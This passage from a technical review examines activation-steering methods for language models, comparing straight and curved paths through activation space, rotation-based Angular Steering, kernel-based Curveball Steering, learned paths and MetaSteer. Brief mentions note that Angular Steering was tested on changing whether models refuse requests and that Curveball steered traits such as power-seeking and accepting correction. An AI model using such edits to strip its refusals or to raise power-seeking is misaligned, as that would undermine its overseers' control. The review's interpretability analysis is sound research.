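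d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2,

which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the outputs for each answer, took square roots, and fitted a spline that stays on the sphere. Squaring the entries of any point on it gives valid probabilities.

The outputs for weekdays also form a loop. When the model answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday more of the remaining probability than Thursday, so neighbouring days have more similar outputs.

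### Distances along the curves

If the activations and outputs have the same geometry, values far apart along one curve should be far apart along the other. The table gives the correlation between distances along the output curve and two kinds of distance between activations.

| Task | Prompts | Along the activation curve | In a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
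| Letters | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The highest correlations are weaker evidence of shared geometry than they seem, because both curves visit the values in the same order. Suppose the 91 ages lay at random points on a high-dimensional sphere. Every step from one age to the next would have about the same length, so the distance along a path through them in order would be roughly proportional to the difference in age. If the steps between outputs were also about equal, the correlation would be close to 1 even without any shared geometry. For weekdays and months, Wurgaft and colleagues took each centroid's position on the activation curve from its angle in the first two principal components instead of from its label, so agreement there is less automatic.

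The straight-line correlations also suggest that both loops bend outside a single plane. On a flat circle with evenly spaced values, straight-line distances and distances around the circle would have a correlation of about 0.99 for seven days and 0.97 for twelve months. The measured correlations are 0.89 for days and 0.53 for months. Part of the shortfall for months has another cause, since even distances along the curve reach a correlation of only 0.89.

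### Straight and curved paths

Let s(u) be the point on the activation curve at position u, and suppose we want to move from h₀ = s(u₀) to h₁ = s(u₁). As t goes from 0 to 1, the two paths are

straight: π(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + t h₁

curved: π(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

The straight path averages the activations, while the curved path averages their positions on the curve and then finds the activation at the average position. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 50 points along each path, put each point into the model at the last token of 16 prompts, and averaged the outputs.

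On a flat circle of radius one, with Monday at 0° and Thursday at 154°, the paths compare as follows.

| Share of the way from Monday to Thursday | Straight: radius | Straight: angle | Curved: radius | Curved: angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0° | 1.00 | 0° |
| 1/4 | 0.54 | 12° | 1.00 | 39° |
| 1/2 | 0.22 | 77° | 1.00 | 77° |
| 3/4 | 0.54 | 143° | 1.00 | 116° |
| 1 | 1.00 | 154° | 1.00 | 154° |

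Both paths are halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday at their midpoints, but the straight path is much closer to the centre. If later layers score each day by a linear function of position in the plane, the differences between the days' scores at the straight path's midpoint are 22% of their size on the circle. Odds of 100 to 1 between two days on the circle would fall to about 3 to 1. The straight path from January to July goes exactly through the centre, where no month is indicated.

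This could explain one of the problems Wurgaft and colleagues observed. Near the middle of a straight path, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any of the task's values. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post about the same experiments, also reports that the model predicted tokens other than days of the week along the straight path.

### Why probability jumps between distant days

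Probability moved steadily from each value to the next along the curved path, but along the straight path it often jumped between values that are not neighbours. Wurgaft and colleagues call these jumps "teleportation" and attribute them to the straight path cutting through the interior of the manifold.

That would not be enough on a flat circle. The angle on the straight path from Monday to Thursday still increases steadily, so the path passes Tuesday and Wednesday in order, but quickly. Each is the nearest day for 14% of the straight path (about seven of 50 points), compared with a third of the curved path. The angle would jump only between exact opposites, such as January and July.

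Bending in other dimensions can produce the rest. Suppose the similarity of two days halves with each day between them, as in the earlier example in which PCA showed a perfect circle in its first plane but put 39% of the variance in two others. The dot product of a point on the straight path with each day's centroid is then

- Monday: (1 − t) + 0.125t
- Tuesday: 0.5(1 − t) + 0.25t
- Wednesday: 0.25(1 − t) + 0.5t
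- Thursday: 0.125(1 − t) + t.

Halfway along, Monday and Thursday both have 0.56, while Tuesday and Wednesday have 0.38. The two days in between are never the closest, so the answer would jump from Monday to Thursday. This would not be visible in a plot of the first two components, which would show an ordinary circle.

The low straight-line correlations fit this explanation, but Wurgaft and colleagues did not test it in Llama. One test would be to repeat the straight path only in the plane of the first two components, keeping the other dimensions at their values on the curve. If the jumps disappeared, the bending would be the likely cause.

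### Measuring how natural the outputs are

Wurgaft and colleagues call an output natural if it resembles those the model produces without any edit. Their measure, which they call energy, compares the output p at each of the 50 points with the nearest point q on the output curve:

E = Σ min −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ),

where the outer sum runs over the 50 points, the minimum is over all q on the curve, and the inner sum runs over the task's values and the "other" category. An output that lies on the curve adds nothing.

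| Task | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

All four differences are statistically significant (p < 0.001). If the model is normally certain of its answer, an output split evenly between Monday and Thursday would add 0.35. The whole difference for weekdays is 0.59, which is less than two such outputs out of 50 would add. The straight path must therefore produce outputs that are close to natural by this measure for most of its length.

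The measure also doesn't penalise jumps. If the output switched directly from a natural answer of "Monday" to a natural answer of "Thursday", the energy would be zero. The evidence for orderly transitions along the curved path therefore comes from plots of the probabilities, because the energy detects only blurred or unrelated outputs.

Another difference is that the straight path replaced the entire activation, whereas the curved path replaced only the 64 components and kept the rest. This should make no difference for weekdays (49 prompts) or letters (48 prompts), because n prompts can differ from their average in at most n − 1 dimensions, and the components cover all of these. For months and ages, the curved path might keep something that the straight path removes. But the ratios are about the same in all four tasks, so this difference is probably not the main reason for the result.

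### Starting from the outputs

In the reverse experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues looked for activations that would produce natural outputs. They chose 20 points along the output curve between two values, then searched for a path of activations that made the model produce those 20 outputs, adjusting ten control points by gradient-based optimisation. The search started from the straight line between the centroids, used only the first 32 principal components, and did not use the activation curve.

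They measured how closely the resulting path followed the activation curve with an R², which is 1 if every point lies on the curve.

| Task | Optimised path | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimised paths moved away from their starting point and toward the curve. This is better evidence of a link than the correlations between distances, because many different activations could produce the same output and the objective did not require the search to find the usual ones.

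Three details make the evidence somewhat weaker. The R² counts only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so the optimised path could move far in other directions without lowering the score. The search used the 32 components along which ordinary activations vary most, which already keeps it close to ordinary activations. For months, letters and ages, the search also slightly penalised activations whose length differed from that of the endpoints. On a circle around the origin, this penalty alone pushes a straight path outward toward the arc. The weekday search had no such penalty and still reached an R² of 0.77.

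### Three ways to measure length

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the straight, curved and optimised paths as shortest paths under three definitions of length. A metric G assigns a matrix to every point in activation space, and the length of a path π is

L(π) = ∫ √( π′(t)ᵀ G(π(t)) π′(t) ) dt,

where π′(t) is the path's velocity. The three metrics are

- Euclidean: G = I
- density: G = I / (αρ(h) + β)
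- pullback: G = JᵀgJ + εI.

The Euclidean metric treats every direction and place alike, so the shortest path is a straight line.

In the density metric, ρ(h) is large where ordinary activations are common and close to zero where they are rare, and α and β are positive constants. Distances through empty regions therefore count as longer, but the metric leads to manifold steering only if the constants lengthen them enough. In the flat circle example, with ρ = 1 on the circle and 0 elsewhere, α = 1 and β = 0.1, each unit of distance counts as 0.95 on the circle and 3.16 off it. The arc from Monday to Thursday goes from an ordinary length of 2.69 to a density length of 2.57, while the straight line goes from 1.95 to 6.17. With β = 2, however, the straight line is again shorter, at 1.38 compared with 1.55 for the arc.

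The choice of path also depends on where the activations lie. Goodfire describe the weekday activations as seven clusters arranged in a circle. If few activations lie between the clusters, density is a reason to go from Monday to Thursday through Tuesday and Wednesday, but not to prefer an arc to a straight line between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues found such gaps in Llama 3.1 8B for weekdays in ordinary text.

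The pullback metric measures an edit by how much it changes the output. The Jacobian matrix J describes how each output changes with each entry of the activation, and g is the metric used for outputs. The term εI gives a small length to movements that do not affect the output.

The choice of g largely determines the result. If the outputs for different days don't overlap, a direct blend from Monday to Thursday covers 90° on the sphere of square-root probabilities, while the route through Tuesday and Wednesday covers 270°. The direct blend is therefore the shortest path unless unnatural outputs are ruled out. Wurgaft and colleagues rule out the blend by measuring length along the output curve. When they dropped this restriction in an experiment with a video model, the optimised path left the activation curve. As they increased the penalty on unnatural outputs, the path returned to the curve.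 The density and pullback metrics therefore agree only if outputs are required to stay natural.

### Grids and cylinders learned from a prompt

Weekdays and ages each have one coordinate. To study concepts with two coordinates, Wurgaft and colleagues used a task in which the model has to learn an arrangement of words from the prompt. They assigned arbitrary nouns, such as "film" and "rain", to the nodes of a 5 × 5 grid or a 9 × 9 cylinder. The prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, each next to the previous one on the grid or cylinder. On the cylinder, the model assigned more than 80% of its probability to words that could come next.

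They averaged the activations for each node and fitted a thin-plate spline, a smooth surface that passes through all the averages. The surface for the grid was dome-shaped, probably because the walk visits the inner nodes more often than the outer ones. For both the grid and the cylinder, distances along the fitted surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the output surface. For straight-line distances, the correlations were 0.90 for the grid and 0.81 for the cylinder. Fel and colleagues used a flexible grid in a similar way to move through a block in SDXL.

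Moving along one coordinate of the surface shifted probability from node to node along one row or column, while the other coordinate barely changed. Straight paths again jumped between distant nodes. The order of these words can't have come from their usual associations in text, so the statistics that produce a circle of months do not explain this surface. The result shows that the two coordinates can be controlled separately, but not that researchers could have discovered them from the activations, because they fitted the surface using the true grid coordinates.

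They also found a second coordinate for weekdays in Llama 3.1 70B. They grouped the prompts by the number of days to add, from 1–5 up to 16–20, and averaged each group separately. The groups formed a stack of circles resembling a curved cylinder. Larger additions made the model less certain. Steering around a circle changed the day while largely preserving the level of uncertainty, and the days still came in order for the first three groups.

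### A video model with a folded curve

The clearest example of a straight line meeting the wrong part of a curve comes from a small video model that Wurgaft and colleagues trained on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rolls back and forth in a valley. The model predicts the next image from the current image and an action. They averaged the model's 64-dimensional image activations for each position of the car and fitted a curve through the averages.

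The two ends of the curve, which represent the left wall and the goal on the right, almost meet, and the curve folds back between them. The straight-line distance between two activations is therefore almost uncorrelated with the distance along the output curve (a correlation of 0.06).

When the researchers moved an activation along the curve and decoded it into an image, the car moved smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along a straight path instead, the car blurred and then appeared at the destination. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes the same experiment and adds that some straight paths crossed the curve at an unrelated position, making the car jump there. This directly shows how folding causes jumps, but the model is much smaller than Llama, and its curve may have a different shape.

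The numerical results for this model are less informative than the images. The "outputs" used for the second curve are probabilities of different positions, calculated by the formula

p_b ∝ exp(−‖v − μ_b‖ / 0.5),

where v is the activation and μ_b is the point on the activation curve for position b. They depend only on how close the activation is to each part of the curve and do not involve the predicted images. It is therefore no surprise that distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.996. The reverse experiment has the same problem. The optimised paths had an average distance of 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines, but the formula almost forces an activation with natural outputs to lie close to the curve.

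### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Researchers can measure the errors of a straight path more exactly when the concept has numerical values. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution, so the researchers could measure the mean and standard deviation of its output.

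The researchers averaged the activations separately for each mean from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation fixed at 100, and the averages formed a curve. They then moved activations from the average for 300 toward the average for 700, either in a straight line or along a spline. On the straight path, the outputs were spread much too widely by the time their mean reached 500. On the spline, their standard deviation stayed near 100.

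It may seem obvious that a point halfway between two distributions should be too wide. An equal mixture of the two would have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. But models produce logits, which are logarithms of probabilities up to a constant, and averaging the logits of the two distributions gives

−½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (2 · 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 · 100²) + constant.

This is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of exactly 100. If activations determined the logits linearly and the logits were perfectly accurate, the straight path would work. The widening must come from this model not fully meeting those conditions. For example, its logits may be inaccurate for numbers far from the mean, or the rescaling of activations before the output may contribute. One therefore can't tell from the concept alone whether straight steering will fail.

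Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with linear probes trained to recognise each mean. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 distorted the spread as well. Steering along a curve fitted through the probe directions kept the spread about right, but only for means between roughly 300 and 500. The probes were 87% to 99% accurate, depending on the layer, yet steering with them did not work well over the whole range of means.

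A curve fitted at one spread may not work at another. Adding separate displacements for the mean and the spread gave sums that did not match the measured averages. Controlling both would require fitting a surface to many combinations of mean and spread instead of fitting two separate curves.

### When the curve makes a difference

Straight and curved paths between neighbouring values are nearly the same. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the arc from Monday to Tuesday is only 3% longer than the straight line, while the arc from Monday to Thursday is 38% longer. *PersonaManifold* (2026), which studies representations of personas in language models, uses the ratio of curved to straight path length to predict whether following the curve will help. When the ratio is low, the two paths nearly coincide. Between some other pairs of personas, the straight path crosses regions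 where no personas were observed. *Curveball Steering* (2026) varied the curvature of synthetic manifolds and found that straight steering became much worse once the curvature passed a certain level, especially for large edits.

Wurgaft and colleagues report no comparison between the spline and a path that goes from Monday to Thursday in three straight segments, through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday. On a flat circle, this path would never come closer to the centre than 0.90 of the radius. If the spline's benefit comes from visiting the days in between, the segmented path would also produce orderly transitions. It would do worse than the spline only if the curve between neighbouring days matters. Without this comparison, the experiments show more clearly that knowing the order of the centroids helps than that a smooth curve does.

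### A repeat with other prompts

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) repeated the four tasks while developing a way to learn paths without labelled centroids. They used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B and 21 wordings of each question. Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they confined both the straight path and the spline to the same 64 components. The energies below are on a different scale from the earlier ones.

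| Task | Energy, spline | Energy, straight path | Target most probable at the end of the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.1011 | 0.1014 | 29% of pairs |
| Months | 0.1152 | 0.1116 | 100% |
| Letters | 0.0232 | 0.0261 | 42% |
| Ages | 0.2076 | 0.1882 | 100% |

The spline's advantage almost disappeared, and for months and ages the straight path was slightly more natural. The weekday result is little help in comparing the two paths, because neither steered the model reliably. The most probable token was a day of the week at only 4% to 5% of the points along either path. With so many wordings, 64 components no longer capture everything that varies between prompts, and the part of the activation that Oozeer and colleagues left unchanged may have kept the model from changing its answer.

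Months and ages are a better test because both methods reached the target every time. The spline took the model through 82% of the months and 95% of the ages between the endpoints, more than the straight path did, but its outputs were no more natural. Passing through the values in order therefore doesn't guarantee more natural outputs. Wurgaft and colleagues did find a difference in naturalness, which may depend on the model version or the wording of the questions.

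### Labels, late layers and natural outputs

To fit a spline, one needs labelled examples of every value and must know the values' order and whether they form a cycle. The same examples give a centroid for each value, so one can make the model answer "Thursday" by inserting the Thursday centroid directly. Straight and curved paths both end at that centroid. The choice of path matters for reaching points between centroids or moving by a chosen amount. It is unclear what such points would mean for weekdays, but they would be useful for continuous quantities such as the mean of a distribution or the position of a car.

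The edits also come late in the model, at layer 28. Feucht and colleagues traced Llama's month sums to layer 18, so the model has already worked out the answer by then. With so few layers left, it would be surprising if activations and outputs had very different geometries. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that all their edits change the output directly, and that useful control will often require changing an intermediate quantity. They tested only the next token, in tasks where the values are the answers. For a concept such as sycophancy, the values would become apparent only over a longer text, and nobody knows whether they form a curve.

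Naturalness is also a questionable standard, because it depends on which inputs define it. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, followed by numbers with a mean of 700. The mean of its output changed quickly, but the spread first widened and took about 300 numbers to return to normal. The model therefore produces widely spread outputs between the two means on unedited inputs, when the evidence has just changed. These outputs look unnatural only in comparison with a curve fitted to lists whose distribution never changes. That curve is a good choice for holding the spread constant, but a path closer to the straight one might better imitate how the model responds when its inputs change.

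A test on values left out of the fit would avoid this problem. One could fit the age curve without ages 40 to 49, move the activation to the point where 45 should be, and check whether the model answers "45". Success would show that the curve predicts activations the researchers had not measured.

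## Rotating activations, and steering when the shape is unknown

For traits such as humour or enthusiasm, researchers usually lack the ordered labels needed to fit a spline and have only a set of examples with the trait and a set without it. The standard edit adds the difference between the two sets' average activations, multiplied by a chosen strength. Newer methods rotate the activation, pass it through a nonlinear map, or learn a path from the model's outputs.

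### Turning the activation within a plane

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, choose two perpendicular directions of length one, b₁ and b₂, and change only the part of the activation h that lies in their plane. That part is p = (b₁·h)b₁ + (b₂·h)b₂. To give it the angle θ, they compute

h* = h − p + ‖p‖(cos θ b₁ + sin θ b₂).

This sets the angle to θ, whatever it was before. The paper also gives a formula for rotating every activation by the same amount, but its experiments set the angle. On a weekday circle, rotating by about 51° would move every day forward by one, while setting the angle would change every day to the same day.

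Suppose an activation measures 0 along b₁, 6 along b₂ and 8 in all its other dimensions together, so its length is 10. We want to strengthen the feature along b₁.

| Edit | Along b₁ | Along b₂ | Everything else | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Rotate to 0° | 6 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Add 6b₁ | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11.7 |
| Add 6b₁, then rescale | 5.1 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 10 |
| Add 20b₁ | 20 | 6 | 8 | 22.4 |
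| Add 20b₁, then rescale | 8.9 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 10 |

The rescaled rows matter because most current language models apply RMSNorm before each attention block and MLP. RMSNorm divides an activation by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. A large addition therefore strengthens the feature but shrinks everything else the next part of the model receives, here from 8 to 3.6. Rotation leaves everything else at 8, but it cannot raise the feature above 6, because it doesn't change the length of the activation's component in the plane.

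Keeping the length constant does not by itself protect the other dimensions, because RMSNorm gives the activation the same length after any of these edits. Vu and Nguyen show that adding a vector to an activation and then rescaling is the same as rotating the activation in the plane that contains both. Their method differs in using one fixed plane for every activation.

The length of the activation does matter in the residual stream. If an edit makes it 22.4 instead of 10, a later layer that adds a vector of length 2 has less than half the relative effect. Vu and Nguyen avoid this by editing, at every layer, the normalised copy that each attention block and MLP reads. An angle is also easier to set than the strength of an added vector, because activations usually get longer from layer to layer, so the same vector has less effect in later layers.

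### Choosing the plane

Vu and Nguyen compute the difference between the two average activations at two places in each layer, and use the difference most similar to all the others as b₁. They then run PCA on all the differences and use the first component, made perpendicular to b₁, as b₂.

The second axis therefore describes how the feature's direction changes from layer to layer. It may not represent a second property of the behaviour, and the procedure doesn't check whether activations form a circle in the plane. If the behaviour depends only on the position along b₁, angles of 60° and −60° have the same effect, and varying that position between its two extremes produces every effect that a full rotation does.

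Even if the plane contains a circle, rotating an activation may move it off the circle, because the rotation is around the origin and the circle may be centred elsewhere. For example, the point (4, 0) lies on a circle of radius 1 centred at (3, 0). Rotating that point by 51° moves it to (2.5, 3.1), which is 3.1 from the circle's centre instead of 1. The attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku can turn the count curve almost onto itself because training shaped the heads and the curve together.

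As a control, Vu and Nguyen rotated activations in a random plane, which had little or no effect in five of six models. This is weaker evidence for their choice of plane than it seems, because in 4,096 dimensions the part of an activation in a random plane is typically only about 2% as long as the whole, so rotating it can hardly change the activation. A fairer control would use an unrelated plane that contains as much of the activation as the chosen one.

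*Selective Steering* (2026) builds on the same rotation and adds a rule for choosing which layers to edit.

### Fluency and other abilities

The main experiments in *Angular Steering* concern whether models refuse requests, and there tuned addition worked about as well as rotation.

Vu and Nguyen also measured perplexity, which is low when the unsteered model assigns high probability to the steered text. They compared their fixed plane with the plane that contains the activation, averaging over angles around the full circle.

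| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane, average | Fixed plane, highest | Activation's own plane, average | Activation's own plane, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 35.1 |

Much of this difference follows from the formula. In the activation's own plane, p is the whole activation, so an angle of 0° replaces it with a multiple of b₁ and erases everything else. Ordinary addition at a finite strength never does this. The comparison shows that a fixed plane is safer over a full turn, but not that it is safer than moderate addition. Low perplexity can also come from repetitive text.

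Accuracy on six benchmarks mostly stayed close to the unsteered models', although Qwen2.5 3B did worse between 160° and 280°. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a score's standard error can be as high as five percentage points. The tests used an adaptive version of the method, which edits an activation only if its component along b₁ is positive. Given the prompts that defined b₁, this component should mostly be negative on ordinary questions, so the method may have made no edits for much of the test. Without the adaptive condition, the two smallest models often produced incoherent text.

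### Steering through a nonlinear map

*Curveball Steering* doesn't assume a particular plane or curve. It uses kernel PCA, which runs PCA on products of the activation's entries without calculating all the products. The method compares activations with

k(x, y) = (x·y + c)ᵖ,

where p is usually 2 or 3. For p = 2, this amounts to an ordinary dot product between lists that contain every entry and every product of two entries. The first 20 components give a map φ from an activation to 20 coordinates, each a polynomial function of the activation.

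In these coordinates, steering is a straight step again. Let u be the direction from the average of the examples without the trait to the average of those with it. For an activation h, the edit is

z = φ(h), z* = z + αu, h* = ψ(z*) + h − ψ(z),

where ψ turns coordinates back into an activation and α is the strength.

Most combinations of coordinates don't match any activation, so coordinates can't be converted back into activations exactly. For example, if one coordinate were x and another x², (2, 5) would be impossible. The researchers therefore use an approximate inverse ψ, a regression fitted to the example activations. Adding h − ψ(z) restores whatever the approximation missed in the original activation, so a step of zero changes nothing.

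This correction keeps other information, but it doesn't always keep the activation in the right place relative to the curve. Suppose the examples lie on a circle of radius one, and an activation sits outside it at (1.1, 0). If ψ returns the nearest point on the circle, (1, 0), it leaves out (0.1, 0). After a quarter turn, the edit adds this difference back to (0, 1) and gives (0.1, 1). The difference pointed away from the circle before the edit, but now points along it.

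### Results by trait

The researchers tested eight traits on Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5 mini. For the first four in the table, the model chose between two answers, and the score is the rise, in percentage points, in the probability of the answer that matches the trait. For the others, an AI judge rated how strongly the model's text showed the trait, and the score is the rise in that rating on a 100-point scale.

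| Trait | Llama: Curveball | Llama: linear | Phi: Curveball | Phi: linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of being an AI | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

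Curveball won seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions. On written text, it won three, linear steering won four, and they tied once. Linear steering was far better at making Llama humorous or rude.

Some of the largest gains may come from a weak baseline. Linear steering strongly changed the text Phi wrote but moved its multiple-choice answers by less than three points. The steering may have been too weak for those questions, since a step in the 20 coordinates is not the same size in activation space. Neither score penalises incoherent text, so the table doesn't show which method has fewer side effects.

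### Different directions for different clusters

To explain the gains, the researchers checked whether one steering direction suits every activation. They clustered activations from layer 10 of Llama that lacked the "accepting correction" trait, then computed the average difference between each cluster and its paired examples with the trait. These local directions differed considerably from the overall direction and fell into separate groups. Small steps through the kernel map also pointed in several distinct directions, depending on the activation.

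But local directions can differ even when one fixed shift would be enough. Suppose the trait adds 1 to one coordinate, while a second coordinate varies in the same way in both sets, for unrelated reasons. One cluster has an average of 2 on the second coordinate and another has −2. If paired examples share half of this variation, the clusters' partners average 1 and −1. The two local directions are then (1, −1) and (1, 1), which are at right angles, although adding (1, 0) to every activation in the set without the trait would give it the other set's distribution.

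The groups might also reflect the format of the questions. The researchers shuffled the answer options, so some pairs go from answer A to answer B and others from B to A. If they recorded activations at the answer, these two kinds of pair would give two groups of directions. This would explain why the groups were clearer for the multiple-choice traits than for written text. Computing the local directions separately for each answer letter would test this explanation.

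The length of the steps gives somewhat better evidence that adapting to the activation helps. A step of fixed size in the 20 coordinates varies in length in activation space, depending on where it starts. In Llama, for the three multiple-choice traits on which Curveball did better than linear steering, the steps tended to be longer when the paired example was further away (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). For accepting correction, where linear steering did better, the correlation was −0.42. For most of the written traits, it was close to zero. Eight traits are too few to establish the pattern, but the results suggest that one could check this correlation before choosing a method.

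The paper's direct measure of curvature is less convincing. The researchers trained several autoencoders that compress activations to fewer coordinates, then divided the length of the shortest path between two points by the straight-line distance. They treat ratios well above 1 as evidence of curvature. But the path length depends on how far the decoder's output moves in activation space, while the straight-line distance uses the compressed coordinates. A decoder that multiplies its input by 10 would give a ratio of 10 for every pair of points, even in a flat space.

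### Learning distances from the outputs

Oozeer and colleagues try to recover the benefits of a fitted curve without labelling each prompt or specifying the order of the values. Their main method trains an encoder, a small neural network φ, to minimise

Σ (‖φ(hᵢ) − φ(hⱼ)‖ − dᵢⱼ)² exp(−0.1dᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over pairs of activations and dᵢⱼ is the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the two prompts. Activations that lead to similar answers therefore end up close together. Other terms train a decoder to rebuild each activation, which makes the whole network an autoencoder. For weekdays, training requires a list of the seven possible answers, but not the correct answer to each prompt.

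To steer between two activations, they place points along a straight line and then move the intermediate points to minimise

Σ √( ‖JₖΔₖ‖² + ε‖Δₖ‖² ).

This is path length under the pullback metric, with the encoder in place of the rest of the model. Δₖ is one step of the path, and Jₖ is the encoder's Jacobian at that point. The encoder therefore predicts little change in the output along a short path.

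The earlier comparison of splines and straight lines came from this study. The table compares the learned path with the better of those two on energy, which measures how unnatural the outputs along a path are. It also gives the average probability of the target answer at the end of the path.

| Task | Energy, learned path | Energy, better baseline | Target probability, learned path | Target probability, baselines |
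|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.009 | 0.101 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Months | 0.046 | 0.112 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Letters | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Ages | 0.531 | 0.188 | 0.79 | 0.14 |

All three methods aim at the same average activation for the target, but the learned path replaces the whole activation, while the spline and the straight line replace only 64 principal components. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unequal. The higher target probabilities cannot come from a better path, because the search keeps the endpoints fixed.

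The lower energy for weekdays and months could have the same cause. The researchers trained 22 versions of the autoencoder on the same 64 components as the baselines, and none steered noticeably better than the straight line. They did not test a straight line that replaces the whole activation, a comparison needed to show that the learned geometry helps.

Another result suggests that the learned path may be nearly straight. For weekdays, Oozeer and colleagues also calculated distances directly from the model's last layers, without an encoder. The resulting paths differed from the learned ones by an average of only 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. They conclude that the encoder is a good substitute for the exact calculation. But both searches began from the same straight line, so they would also agree if neither had moved far from it. Reporting how far each path moved from that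 line would distinguish these explanations.

The choice of distance may explain the method's unnatural outputs for ages. As in the weekday example for the pullback metric, if the outputs for different ages barely overlap, the shortest path skips the ages in between. The learned path passed through only 14% of the intermediate ages, compared with 95% for the spline.

The researchers also tried a version that uses no outputs. It links neighbouring activations and measures how differently random walks from two activations spread through the links. This version would be most useful for a behaviour with no list of possible answers, but it was one of the versions that steered no better than moving along a straight line.

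### Adapting to the context without a geometric model

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) steers without modeling the shape of a concept. It adds a small trainable matrix to each of the four weight matrices in an attention block, and trains these additions on pairs of preferred and rejected responses covering many concepts. The prompt states the concept to express. The additions stay fixed after training, but their effect varies because attention depends on the context.

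On the AxBench steering benchmark, the method had a higher combined score than prompting in all six models tested (1.55 versus 1.32 for Llama 3.1 8B). Its outputs were also more fluent in every model, but they followed the original instruction less well in five of the six. The method had not been trained on the test concepts, although its training data came from the same source as the benchmark. A separate benchmark for personality traits could not distinguish the method from prompting well, because both scored close to the maximum.

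### Geometry or added flexibility

The methods have different requirements, and the studies check for different side effects.

| Method | Data for fitting | Additional work | Fluency or side effects measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular Steering | About 900 prompts in two sets | A small calculation at every layer | Perplexity and six small benchmarks |
| Curveball Steering | About 2,000 to 5,000 paired examples per trait | Compares each new activation with up to 2,000 stored ones | None in the main comparison |
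| Learned paths | About 1,000 prompts per task and a list of answers | About 30 seconds to find each path | Naturalness of the next token |
| MetaSteer | Preference pairs for many concepts | Training through the whole model, little afterwards | Fluency and instruction following |

Curveball's comparisons take thousands of times more computation than adding a vector, but they should need only about 1% as many multiplications as running Llama 3.2 1B. Computation is therefore unlikely to be a reason to choose one method over the other.

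The reason the more complex methods sometimes do better is less clear. Each can change the activation in ways that adding a single vector cannot, and this would help even if the change did not follow the shape of a feature. Jafari and colleagues get good results with a flexible edit and no geometric model. A nonlinear method's success is therefore not evidence of a manifold by itself, though geometry may still play a role, since attention may follow curved structure without anyone specifying it.

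*Curveball Steering* reports a synthetic experiment in which linear steering did badly at high curvature, but this may have been mainly because it overshot. The experiment seems to provide a cleaner test because the researchers chose the shape. They placed two groups of points on a sphere of radius 10/κ, where κ is the curvature, and Curveball got closer to the target group than linear steering did in 72.9% of the settings. But increasing κ from 1 to 20 shrinks the radius from 10 to 0.5 while the range of steering strengths stays the same, so a given straight step becomes 20 times as large relative to the sphere.

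Curveball was also less able to overshoot. In this experiment, its approximate inverse returned a weighted average of the original points, which keeps the steered point near them at any steering strength, except for the part of the activation added back afterwards. A linear edit that stops at the target group's average would also limit overshooting. Comparing Curveball with that edit, and scaling the steps to the size of the sphere, would show how much of Curveball's advantage comes from following the curve.

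For real traits, researchers could add a different vector to each cluster of activations, which would adapt the change to the activation without a curved map. They could also keep Curveball's polynomial coordinates but replace the principal components with 20 random combinations of those coordinates. If either control worked as well as Curveball at the same level of fluency, flexibility would explain the results more simply than geometry. A geometric method should have a clearer advantage at intermediate strengths absent from the fitting data. For instance, if the examples contained only neutral and extremely enthusiastic text, a map that had captured the shape of enthusiasm should also produce mild enthusiasm on new prompts without making the text less fluent.
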